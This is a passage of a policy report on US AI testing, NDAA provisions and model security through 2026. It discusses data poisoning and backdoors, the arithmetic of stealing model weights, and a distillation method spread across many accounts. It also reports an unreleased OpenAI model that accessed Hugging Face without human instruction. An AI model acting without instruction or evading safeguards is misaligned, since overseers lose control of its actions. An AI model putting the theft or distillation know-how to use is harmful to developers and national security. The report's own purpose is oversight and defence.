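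NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased leading models. It did not name those models, give their scores or say whether any developer had delayed or changed a release because of a test. By then the main published reports covered about seven models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and five Chinese ones. Even if all seven count towards the total, more than 30 evaluations have no public report. NIST's list of the centre's publications, which runs to November 2026, shows no report devoted to an American model after the one on o1 in December 2024.

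Much of what the public knows about the American models comes from reports on Chinese models, which include American ones for comparison. For example, the appendix to the GLM-5.2 report gives Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. Publishing less about American models can be sensible, because a company that volunteers an unreleased model expects confidentiality, and details of a weakness could help attackers before the developer fixes it. But these reasons weaken once a model has been on sale for months and the developer has fixed the weakness. Congress and customers can currently compare Chinese models with American ones in detail, but they must largely trust the government and the companies about the American models themselves.

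### Other testers and platforms

CAISI draws on other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members may take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback on them. The taskforce has grown to more than ten agencies, but NIST doesn't name those that have joined since 2024. The growth is also hard to measure because the original list included both whole departments and agencies within them. How much the new members help depends on whether they provide specialists and secure computers or only attend meetings.

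On 27 July 2026, NIST also announced Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a separate platform run by another NIST division. Data owners submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on data the developers have never seen. The first three tasks all involve image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). The hidden data make the design similar to TrojAI's backdoor competition. AITE could eventually help a defence buyer find out whether a model works on new data, but its first tasks do not test whether an enemy could subvert a model or whether someone could use it for an attack.

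### A sharper focus or a narrower one

Supporters could reasonably say that little of value was lost. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. The published record partly supports this. The old institute's tests of Claude and o1 had also concentrated on hacking, biology and software, where testers can check an answer or run an attack. Work on those subjects has since become more detailed. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks and the first from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A month later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra ability a person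 gains from using a model. Uplift reflects the danger more closely than a score on exam questions, since a model can recite facts that are available in any library.

Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The omission of autonomy from the mandate and the lack of reports on American models fit that reading. So does the removal of misinformation and diversity from NIST's risk guide, although the institute's published tests had never measured either. The reading fits less well for dangers that arise during development. In autumn 2026 the centre published advice on preparing for incidents that occur while companies train and test their models, which suggests that "demonstrable risks" can expand to include problems that have already happened.

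By then the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the government had started to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

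The budget limits the centre under either reading. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Pentagon also requested $10 million for GARD alone in fiscal 2024. With so little money, every report on a Chinese model takes staff and computing time that could have gone to studying an American one. The government has not published a comparable figure for the centre's staff.

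Its leadership has been unstable as well. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Also in April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By October the administration was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the two men. Critics told the Associated Press that this could lead to politicised or muted findings. A reported halt to publication over the summer had already raised that worry. Others hoped that working closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

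## Congress writes AI evaluation into defence law, December 2025 onwards

While CAISI tested commercial models under voluntary agreements, Congress turned to the AI that the Pentagon uses. The NDAA for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Basumallik and colleagues at the Institute for Law and AI count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, many of which promote wider use of AI. Section 1533 matters most for testing because it orders the Pentagon to write one method for assessing AI models and apply it. The National Academies had found no such common method in the Air Force in 2023.

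### One framework for the whole Pentagon

Section 1533 sets up a cross-functional team, with members from across the department, under the CDAO. ETO AGORA's archive copy of the text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), lists the other members, including the AI and information chiefs of the services and combatant commands, the research under secretary, and the officials in charge of each service's purchasing. The operational test office is not on the list, though the secretary may add it. Congress has long kept operational testers independent of buyers for major weapons, but here it guaranteed a seat only to the buyers.

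The team's framework must cover performance standards, records of how developers built a model, test procedures, the Pentagon's ethical principles, security requirements, and how long a validation lasts. The law sets no pass marks. For the truck recogniser, the team would still have to decide who measures precision and recall, which pictures to use, and whether the result remains valid after the model is retrained.

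The law also requires the team to set levels of assessment according to "ultimate use case-based risk". One office may use a language model to suggest headlines for a base newsletter, while another uses the same model to summarise intercepted messages. The second use deserves much harder tests. Sorting projects by risk is better than the Pentagon's 2018 rule, which left those under $15 million to the individual services. But the law does not define risk or specify the number of levels, and Basumallik and colleagues argue that Congress should have given more guidance.

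Sorting by use also depends on noticing when the use changes. If the newsletter office starts pasting intelligence reports into its chatbot, the risk rises even though the model is the same. The law requires the team to create a process for submitting and approving uses, but that process would catch the change only if the office reported it.

Another clause calls for procedures that let the Pentagon rely on assessments by other executive agencies. CAISI is the obvious candidate, since it already tests many of the commercial models that the Pentagon might buy. Reusing its results would save time, but a good score on hacking challenges is little evidence that a model summarises intercepted messages accurately. The clause therefore works best for properties that tend to stay the same across uses, such as how easily a planted instruction hijacks the model, though even these can change when the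 Pentagon connects the model to its own tools and data.

By January 2027 the secretary must also name "functional leads", organisations that know a field well enough to set standards for AI in it. The CDAO takes that role for business systems and gives department-wide guidance on commercial models. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO's organisation the Super Intelligence Office but left its mission unchanged, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

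### Which systems count as major

The law makes assessment compulsory only for a "major artificial intelligence system", which must meet three conditions:

- It is part of an information system, or materially affects one, that federal security rules rate as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other work, such as personnel management.

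Suppose 100,000 staff use a chat assistant to draft memos and search personnel records. The assistant easily meets the user threshold, and personnel management is one of the listed functions. A breach of the records could do serious harm, so the assistant also meets the security condition, and the Pentagon must assess it. If the same assistant ran on an isolated website with no link to anything sensitive, it might not count as major, even with 100,000 users.

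Suppose 60 analysts use an aid that ranks possible targets from drone footage. The aid feeds a command network and supports military operations, but the law does not require the Pentagon to assess it because it has fewer than 500 users. This is so even if each analyst considers 20 of its suggestions a day, which means it influences 1,200 judgements daily.

Other rules may not fill the gap. The directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets to an analyst. The operational test office's 2024 manual may apply, depending on the programme. The cross-functional team could also apply its framework to smaller systems, since the law requires one covering all the models the Pentagon uses. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how far the framework would govern systems below the threshold. They also pointed out that some of the most powerful systems might have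 very few users.

The law does not define "users" or "system", and much depends on both. If "users" includes everyone who acts on the aid's rankings, such as pilots and commanders, an aid with 60 analysts could have 600 users. If ten units each have 60 analysts on the same software, the Pentagon could count that as one major system or ten minor ones. An office that wanted to avoid an assessment would have an incentive to define "system" narrowly.

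Some cut-off is reasonable, because assessing every small tool would use up the testers' time. But the number of users is a poor measure of danger for software that helps choose targets. Congress could have kept the 500-user rule for office software and dropped it for anything that influences the use of force.

### Is the timetable too slow?

These are the main dates in the sections on assessment, sandboxes (isolated computing environments for trying out AI) and future AI.

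| Date | What the law requires | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Set up the sandbox task force and the AI Futures Steering Committee | 1534, 1535 |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the cross-functional team | 1533 |
| 1 August 2026 | Brief Congress on the sandbox task force's goals | 1534 |
| 1 January 2027 | Name functional leads | 1533 |
| 31 January 2027 | Send Congress the steering committee's report | 1535 |
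| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major systems | 1533 |

The Pentagon has 530 days from the law's enactment to finish the framework, and then seven months to assess every major system. Basumallik and colleagues object that developers release new frontier models many times a year. If a supplier replaced its model every four months, it would release four replacements before the framework was due and six before the assessments were due. In CAISI's tests, a Chinese model that anyone could download in June 2026 matched the cyber skills of a leading American model from February, only four months earlier.

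They also concede, in Congress's favour, that standards fixed in a statute may go out of date and are hard to change. This is a good reason to leave out test scores. If Congress had demanded 80 per cent on a public science test in December 2025, every serious model might pass by 2028, some because their developers had trained them on the questions. But the reason does not apply to every number. A rule that a recognition system may mistake a civilian bus for a military truck in fewer than 1 per cent of trials depends on what a commander can tolerate, so better models do not make it obsolete.

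The danger of outdated thresholds does not explain why the Pentagon needs almost 18 months to write procedures. Some useful ones are already familiar, such as hiding test examples from developers and retesting a model after it is retrained. Congress could have asked for an interim framework within six months and a fuller one later. A better argument for the timetable is that agencies miss unrealistic deadlines. In 2021 the Pentagon gave itself 150 days to produce a responsible AI plan and finished it late, and developing a common test method for every service is much harder.

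The criticism of the timetable seems right, but the bigger weakness may be that the law sets a date for first assessing major systems but no date for reassessing them after January 2028. If a supplier replaced a model in March 2028, the existing assessment would soon describe software that nobody uses. The framework must include "time periods for validating" models, and the team could use that phrase to give each assessment an expiry date.

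Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, worried that the framework might emphasise safety less than the law's wording suggests, because the Pentagon's leaders had told staff to accept more risk so that they could move faster.

### A policy for AI that does not exist yet

Section 1535 creates the AI Futures Steering Committee, whose first duty is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach artificial general intelligence (AGI). ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists 13 senior officials as members. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. As with the cross-functional team, the operational test director is not among the named members.

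The final law does not define AGI. According to Kraus, an earlier version required the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used an IBM definition that requires a system to match or exceed human intelligence on any task. A system that outperforms people at planning and programming but fails at some simple visual puzzles would meet only the first definition. Without a definition in the law, the committee can avoid that dispute and write rules for particular abilities. It could, for example, decide which tests an AI agent must pass before it gets access to a live command network.

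The committee must consider how people could override such a system through technical or other controls. It must also forecast how AI will develop, study what adversaries are doing, and estimate the money and staff the Pentagon will need. What counts as "more advanced than any existing" will change as AI develops, so a policy for systems beyond those of December 2025 may describe products already on sale when the report comes out.

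The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. It may have a classified annex, but the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. If the Pentagon complies, the report will be one of the few results of these provisions that outsiders are certain to see. The committee continues until the end of 2027 but doesn't have to write another report.

Congress gave the committee no staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months. Even if it started on time, it could meet only three or four times before reporting. Basumallik and colleagues think its busy members may hand the work to subordinates, who would be more likely to write an acceptable report than to settle disagreements between the services. Basumallik and colleagues still see value in making senior officials consider the subject at all.

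### Sandboxes, intelligence agencies and waivers

Section 1534 requires a task force to spread AI sandboxes across the Pentagon. A supply clerk could use one to test an AI agent on invented orders without the risk of sending real ammunition to the wrong base. The provision covers beginners as well as programmers. The task force must also write common requirements for the sandboxes, according to the Congressional Research Service.

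Sandbox trials can reveal faults early, but a successful trial does not replace an operational test. The invented orders may be tidier than real ones, and the clerk may be more careful in a demonstration than at the end of a night shift. Basumallik and colleagues observe that the sandbox section gives little guidance on how officials should decide when a tool is ready to leave the sandbox. Section 1533 does not settle this either. Its definition of a major system excludes anything used only for research or testing, so the compulsory assessment may come after a tool is already in use.

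For the intelligence agencies, section 6603 requires standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". The text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* calls for benchmarks and methods covering qualities including performance, fairness and lawfulness. Its examples of common uses are machine translation, object detection and object recognition, which conventional tests suit better than they suit a chatbot's open-ended answers.

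The section also calls for standards for secure computers on which agencies can test a model before buying it, at whatever classification level they need. An agency could then test a translation model on real intercepts instead of relying on its score on news articles. The section sets no deadlines. Because the NSA belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, its systems may have to meet these standards as well as the Pentagon's framework.

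Under the section, the new provisions do not authorise intelligence officers to tell suppliers to make a model favour a particular viewpoint. ETO AGORA's summary describes this as a prohibition, but the wording leaves open whether an official could find the authority elsewhere.

Under section 1061, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. The notice must be unclassified but may include a classified annex, and the Pentagon does not have to publish it.

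This helps Congress tell whether the Pentagon is using the review process or going around it, which outsiders could not tell in 2023. But the notice does not have to include test results. Section 1061 also does not require a second notice if the Pentagon extends a six-month waiver to three years, and Basumallik and colleagues recommend adding that requirement.

### What the Pentagon has done so far

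Basumallik and colleagues found no public information by 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for creating the steering committee, showing whether it existed or had met. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced it since. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because the law does not require it to tell anyone that the committee has started work. Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March for a staff briefing within 60 days on plans for the committee, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

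The cross-functional team is also hard to check from outside. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each step, including creating the team, so if it finishes the framework a year late, the briefing can be a year late too. Congress would have to notice that the briefing was missing and ask about it.

### The fiscal 2027 bill

Congress began revising these rules before most of the deadlines. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the next NDAA, based on its own bill from June and the bill the House passed on 22 July. The negotiated text is not yet law, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had differences to settle.

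The House version contains several sections on testing in general, covering the operational test office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports, a national register of test facilities, regional test hubs, and an alternative test route for certain programmes. Another section sets up a trial of automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems.

The two armed services committees put the more ambitious AI proposals in their May and June drafts, which the negotiators were free to change or drop. One proposal would have given the Pentagon a central programme for reporting AI incidents. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* defines an incident broadly enough to include near misses, such as when an image-recognition system marks a school bus as a military truck and an analyst catches the mistake. The programme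 would protect soldiers and contractors from retaliation if they reported a problem in good faith. For the most serious problems, the Pentagon would have to confirm that a fix was in place before continuing to use the system.

Incident reports can reveal failures too rare for tests to find. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a chat assistant fails in less than one answer in 10,000, testers would need 29,956 trials without a failure. If 100,000 people each asked it one question a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce about ten failures daily. But users have to notice a failure before they can report it. Report counts are also misleading without the number of uses, since a popular system with 40 reports may be safer than an obscure one with ten.

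The House draft would also have told the CDAO to aim to make new AI systems available on shared Pentagon platforms within 30 days of their public release. It required security tests, including simulated attacks, and compliance with existing test rules. Annual reports to Congress would have had to cover progress towards the 30-day goal, but not how often the new systems failed. The draft listed several earlier laws that the fast process had to fit, but section 1533 was not among them. Thirty days may be enough to run thousands of automated questions through a chatbot, but probably not to find out how a headquarters staff performs with it during an exercise.

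The House draft gave the Pentagon a year to rewrite its autonomous weapons policy and let it set most of the standards. The draft also extended the policy to AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force. The aid with 60 users would therefore need testing in proportion to its risk, which section 1533 does not guarantee.

The Senate committee wanted to put much more into statute. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the committee's draft would have written the existing weapon review into law, with criteria for testing. The draft would have required that operators have a way to stop a weapon and that the weapon record how it selected targets. It also included a database of failures and near misses, and a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. At the same time, it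 urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest having the rules expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review them in case they have proved too rigid or gone out of date. They also note that the Senate draft did not specify what would happen to the existing waiver for urgent military need.

The Senate draft would require the operational test office to make sure these weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

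## Protecting models from theft and sabotage, 2023 to 2026

Even an excellent assessment under section 1533 gives little assurance if an enemy later tampers with the model or steals a copy. In 2023 the NSA set up a centre to work on both risks, and Congress addressed them in other sections of the fiscal 2026 defence law.

### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker's first chance to sabotage a model comes while developers are collecting training data. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a brief from a laboratory that tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned that an attacker could poison the data so that a model's goals differ from what its commanders intended. Reading through the data is a weak defence. If an attacker has poisoned 250 documents in a million, someone who reads 1,000 at random has only about a 22 per cent chance of finding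 even one, and then has to recognise it. It is more effective for developers to record where each dataset came from and sign it digitally, so that they can detect later changes. Backdoor detectors are not yet reliable enough to catch everything these measures miss.

A finished model is a file, and someone can tamper with it on its way to the user. Some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as the user loads the model. Developers can avoid this by using a format that holds only numbers. They can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, which changes if even one weight changes. If the fingerprint matches, the user has the file the supplier released, but still has to trust the supplier.

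Insiders are harder to stop, because an engineer who works on the weights already has permission to open them. A company can vet its staff, give as few of them access as possible, log every copy, and require a second person to approve large transfers.

An outsider who breaks in still has to get the weights out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, copying it takes

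8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

If the company caps the connection at one megabit a second, the same theft takes about 93 days. The capped line can still carry about 31,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, enough for some 600 people receiving answers at 50 tokens a second. The cap does not stop a thief who walks out with a disk, so the company also needs physical security.

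None of this prevents distillation, in which a rival copies a model through its answers. The rival sends the model many questions *x*, collects the answers *y*, and trains a new model *q* to make those answers as likely as possible, by minimising

−Σ log *q*(*y* | *x*)

The rival never obtains the weights, and its copy is imperfect, but the copy may gain much of the original's skill cheaply. At $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000. If the rival spread the questions over 1,000 accounts, each account would send 1,000, no more than a busy programmer might.

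A company therefore has to check who its customers are and look for accounts that act together. Sharing information with competitors would also help, since a copier can use several companies' models. A July 2026 bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would extend existing legal protections for sharing threat information to cover threats against AI. A trade association quoted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) noted that the bill protects only good-faith security work and does not excuse anticompetitive conduct. Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that House members proposed in October having NIST write guidance against distillation. One sponsor argued that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

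Attackers can also manipulate a model once it is in use, through jailbreaks or planted instructions like those in CAISI's hijacking tests. Training makes models more resistant but not immune, so the Pentagon also has to limit the damage a hijacked model can do. For example, it could let an assistant read email but require a person to approve anything the assistant sends.

### What it would take to stop a state

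In 2024 the think tank RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes five levels of security, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
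| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' hackers in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between levels 4 and 5. Level 5 attackers also have techniques years ahead of anything public, and access that their state has built up over decades, so a company cannot reach that level by buying more of the usual security products. RAND recommended starting early on three slow projects: physical limits on how fast data can leave places that store weights, hardware that lets a model answer questions without releasing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

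Isolating model weights is difficult for a company that sells a chatbot to the public, because it may keep copies in many data centres. Suppose ten sites each have an independent 1 per cent chance of theft in a year. The chance of theft from at least one site is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If the company protects only the site that serves the military, cutting the risk there to 0.1 per cent, the total falls to just 8.7 per cent. Unless the military version differs in some important way, a spy can steal any of the other nine copies instead.

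### The NSA AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the NSA AI Security Center in September 2023. It became part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already exchanged threat information with defence companies. The NSA is well placed for this work because it spies on foreign hackers and breaks into networks itself, so it knows methods that commercial security firms may never have seen.

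The centre's public guidance is more conventional. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which it published in April 2024 with other American and allied agencies, is for organisations that run a model someone else built. It recommends checking that nobody has altered the model, storing its weights in a separate and tightly restricted part of the network, and evaluating it again after an update. *AI Data Security*, from May 2025, explains how to track where data came from and detect changes to it. Following all of this advice would make an organisation much safer from criminals, but it falls well short of RAND's fifth level.

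The fiscal 2025 defence law gave the centre a statutory basis, as Kraus notes. Section 6601 of the next year's law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), added a requirement for guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The NSA director must identify weaknesses that states could use for theft or sabotage, and the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary's own AI progress if it gained access to them. The supply-chain requirement extends beyond weights, since a stolen training method could be worth more than a model that will be out of date in a year.

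The director may work with companies and researchers and lend them computing power, but only if they agree. The NSA may issue the guidance in classified form, which would let it describe real attacks but would keep the details from developers without clearances. Section 6601 sets no deadline and does not require companies to follow the guidance.

ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a separate, more specific Senate bill from Todd Young and Mark Kelly. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the bill's guidance would have to cover protection of weights, insider threats, network access and counterintelligence. The NSA would report to the intelligence committees within 180 days and again a year later. The reports would at least show Congress whether the work had been done, though companies could still ignore the guidance.

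### Security rules for military AI

Congress required the Pentagon to secure its own AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, gave the secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide security policy. The policy must address most of the attacks described above by name, including tampering, extraction, planted instructions and malicious code in model files. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring systems against corruption, and requirements for training staff.

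The secretary also had to review the department's practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August. The report must cover gaps in security, commercial tools that could fill them, and the risks from AI that staff use without permission. Oddly, the policy was due eleven weeks before the report on the weaknesses it was meant to fix. An early policy can deal with obvious dangers, but the Pentagon may soon need to revise it to reflect the review.

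Section 1513 requires the secretary to write a security framework for companies that supply AI and put its requirements into defence contracts (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The requirements apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI the Pentagon has acquired, and they cover the weights, source code, training data and software used to evaluate the model. Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, so a company hosting the truck recogniser's training pictures would have lighter duties than one holding the weights of a model that can attack networks.

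For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". That is a demanding standard for a commercial company, but it does not correspond to a particular RAND level, and the word "similar" gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion. The secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI, but the law does not specify how much delay is acceptable to make a theft less likely. Delay is also easier to measure than the benefits, because nobody can count the thefts that security work prevents.

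Section 1513 also covers only AI that the Pentagon has acquired. A developer may use its strongest model internally for months before anyone can buy it, and spies would probably prefer to steal that model. In August 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about incidents involving unreleased models, including one from OpenAI that accessed the AI company Hugging Face without human instruction (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Banks suggested that such models may fall outside existing oversight and recommended stronger protection against theft by China and others.

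### The ban on DeepSeek

Section 1532 addresses sabotage more simply, by excluding a supplier. Within 30 days of the law's enactment, the Pentagon had to require the removal of AI developed by DeepSeek, by its parent High Flyer, or by companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* also forbids contractors to use such AI in performing a defence contract. Contractors could still use DeepSeek for unrelated commercial work. According to Kraus, section 6604 bans DeepSeek's app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

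For companies based in China and other covered nations that fall outside the compulsory ban, the secretary only has to "consider" guidance excluding products that pose a risk. DeepSeek is no longer the obvious Chinese model to worry about. In 2026, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which the law does not automatically ban, had the strongest cyber skills of any model with published weights.

The law firm Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* compares the ban with the 2019 defence law's exclusion of telecommunications equipment, particularly Huawei's. Such a rule is harder to enforce for AI than for equipment an inspector can find, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, retrain them and sell the result under another name. The ban covers "successor" AI developed by DeepSeek, but does not clearly cover a version modified by an American company.

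Banning a supplier still makes some sense when testers cannot show that a model is free of backdoors. But the Pentagon may give up a useful product without evidence of sabotage. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek, it found poor defences but no planted backdoor. The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, counterterrorism and other military operations, and "mission critical functions". The Pentagon can therefore continue to study Chinese models, but the last exception could cover much ordinary use.

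### Deadlines and outside checks

Congress did not require the Pentagon to publish the section 1512 policy or report, so outsiders may not know whether it met the deadlines. About three weeks before the report was due, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as still owed to Congress. As the lawyer Ferraro pointed out in *CMMC For AI* (2026), section 1513 required a progress update by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework itself.

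Congress told the Pentagon to build that framework onto existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect certain government data. Ferraro notes that CMMC began with the fiscal 2020 defence law and reached its final form only in autumn 2025. If the AI requirements took as long, they would arrive around 2031.

CMMC's first phase relies mainly on contractors assessing themselves. The second, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many of them to get a certificate from an outside assessor. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase and began a review to reduce the burden on companies while preserving security, according to the Washington Examiner.

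The suspension does not cancel contractors' existing security duties, and a company that knowingly lies about meeting them can still face a fraud claim. But the Pentagon will more often have to rely on contractors' own assessments of whether they comply. Self-assessment is least reliable against foreign intelligence services, the attackers that matter most here, because a company may believe its network is secure while they are inside it.

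The immediate loss for AI security is probably small. CMMC was designed to protect government data, and a commercial model's weights usually belong to the company, so a second-phase certificate might have shown little about how well the company guarded them. The greater loss may come later, when the section 1513 requirements are ready and the Pentagon has no established system of outside assessors to check compliance.

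### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require large AI contractors to report regularly on their own security (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The secretary would have to issue reporting rules within 180 days of enactment for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions.

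The companies would disclose their security practices, who has access to the weights and training, any suspected serious incidents, and cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instruction. At least once every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

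The case for incident reports is strong. Commanders need to know quickly if an enemy steals the weights of a model that the military uses, but the company that lost them has reasons to keep an embarrassing theft quiet. Banks argued that adversaries are working to steal American technology and "exploit any weak link". In a clip described in Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he was particularly concerned about Chinese nationals working in US AI labs. But nationality alone is a crude test of loyalty, and a company that relied on it could lose good researchers and overlook an American who might sell secrets because they needed money.

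A report within 72 hours of discovery is useful only if the company discovers the theft. In the Hugging Face incident, it took several days to identify OpenAI's model as responsible, and a skilled spy would try much harder to stay hidden. The seven-day limit also leaves some room for delay, because it begins only when the company decides that the problem is material.

The reporting burden depends largely on what counts as an incident. Gillibrand's own bill from June, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), used the same 72-hour and seven-day limits and included attempts by foreign adversaries to gain access. A large company may face such attempts every day, most of them crude emails that its filters stop. If it had to report each one, Pentagon staff could miss a serious case among thousands of trivial ones. To reduce this problem, the June bill required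 guidance with examples. It also directed the reports to the NSA AI Security Center and Cyber Command, which could compare attacks on different companies.

The 90-day certificate looks harder to justify. Staff join, leave and change projects all the time, so a company would have to keep its access records constantly ready for an executive to sign at least four times a year. The information is also sensitive, because a single Pentagon file showing who can open the weights at every major supplier would be very useful to a foreign recruiter. The Pentagon could get much of the benefit by inspecting the records on the company's premises instead.

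The $100 million threshold spares small firms these costs, but it has the same weakness as the Pentagon's $15 million rule of 2018, since a start-up with a $20 million contract might hold the weights of a targeting model. The threshold may also be unclear in practice. Vincent notes that in 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier AI companies worth up to $200 million each. All four meet the threshold if the ceiling counts, but perhaps not if only the money spent does. Gillibrand's June bill avoided this problem by applying its reporting rules to suppliers of frontier models that the secretary designates as significant for national security, whatever the contract is worth.

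Representative Ronny Jackson proposed a less demanding alternative in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon write guidance on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting unusual behaviour, but contractors would not have to adopt it. Such guidance could help companies that want to improve and would place almost no burden on others, but the Pentagon would not learn of a theft through it. It would learn of one through the Banks–Gillibrand reports, although these would not require companies to reach any particular level of protection. To require that, the Pentagon would still need to finish the section 1513 framework and find a way to enforce it.

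## The Pentagon puts speed first, 2025 to 2026

While Congress was giving the Pentagon new duties to test and secure AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was shrinking the office that oversees operational testing.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth's memo of 27 May, limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

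The size of the cut depends on whether one counts staff, authorised posts or spending. The office had 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so the new limit of 45 was a little under half. But many civilian posts were vacant, and authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from lawmakers released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The $300 million saving would be about 80 per cent of the office's yearly cost, which CBS News put at roughly $377 million. Cutting 96 posts cannot save that much, so most of the money must have gone on contractors and other support. One contractor managed the Pentagon's raw test data, and the office's staff lost access to the data for about two months.

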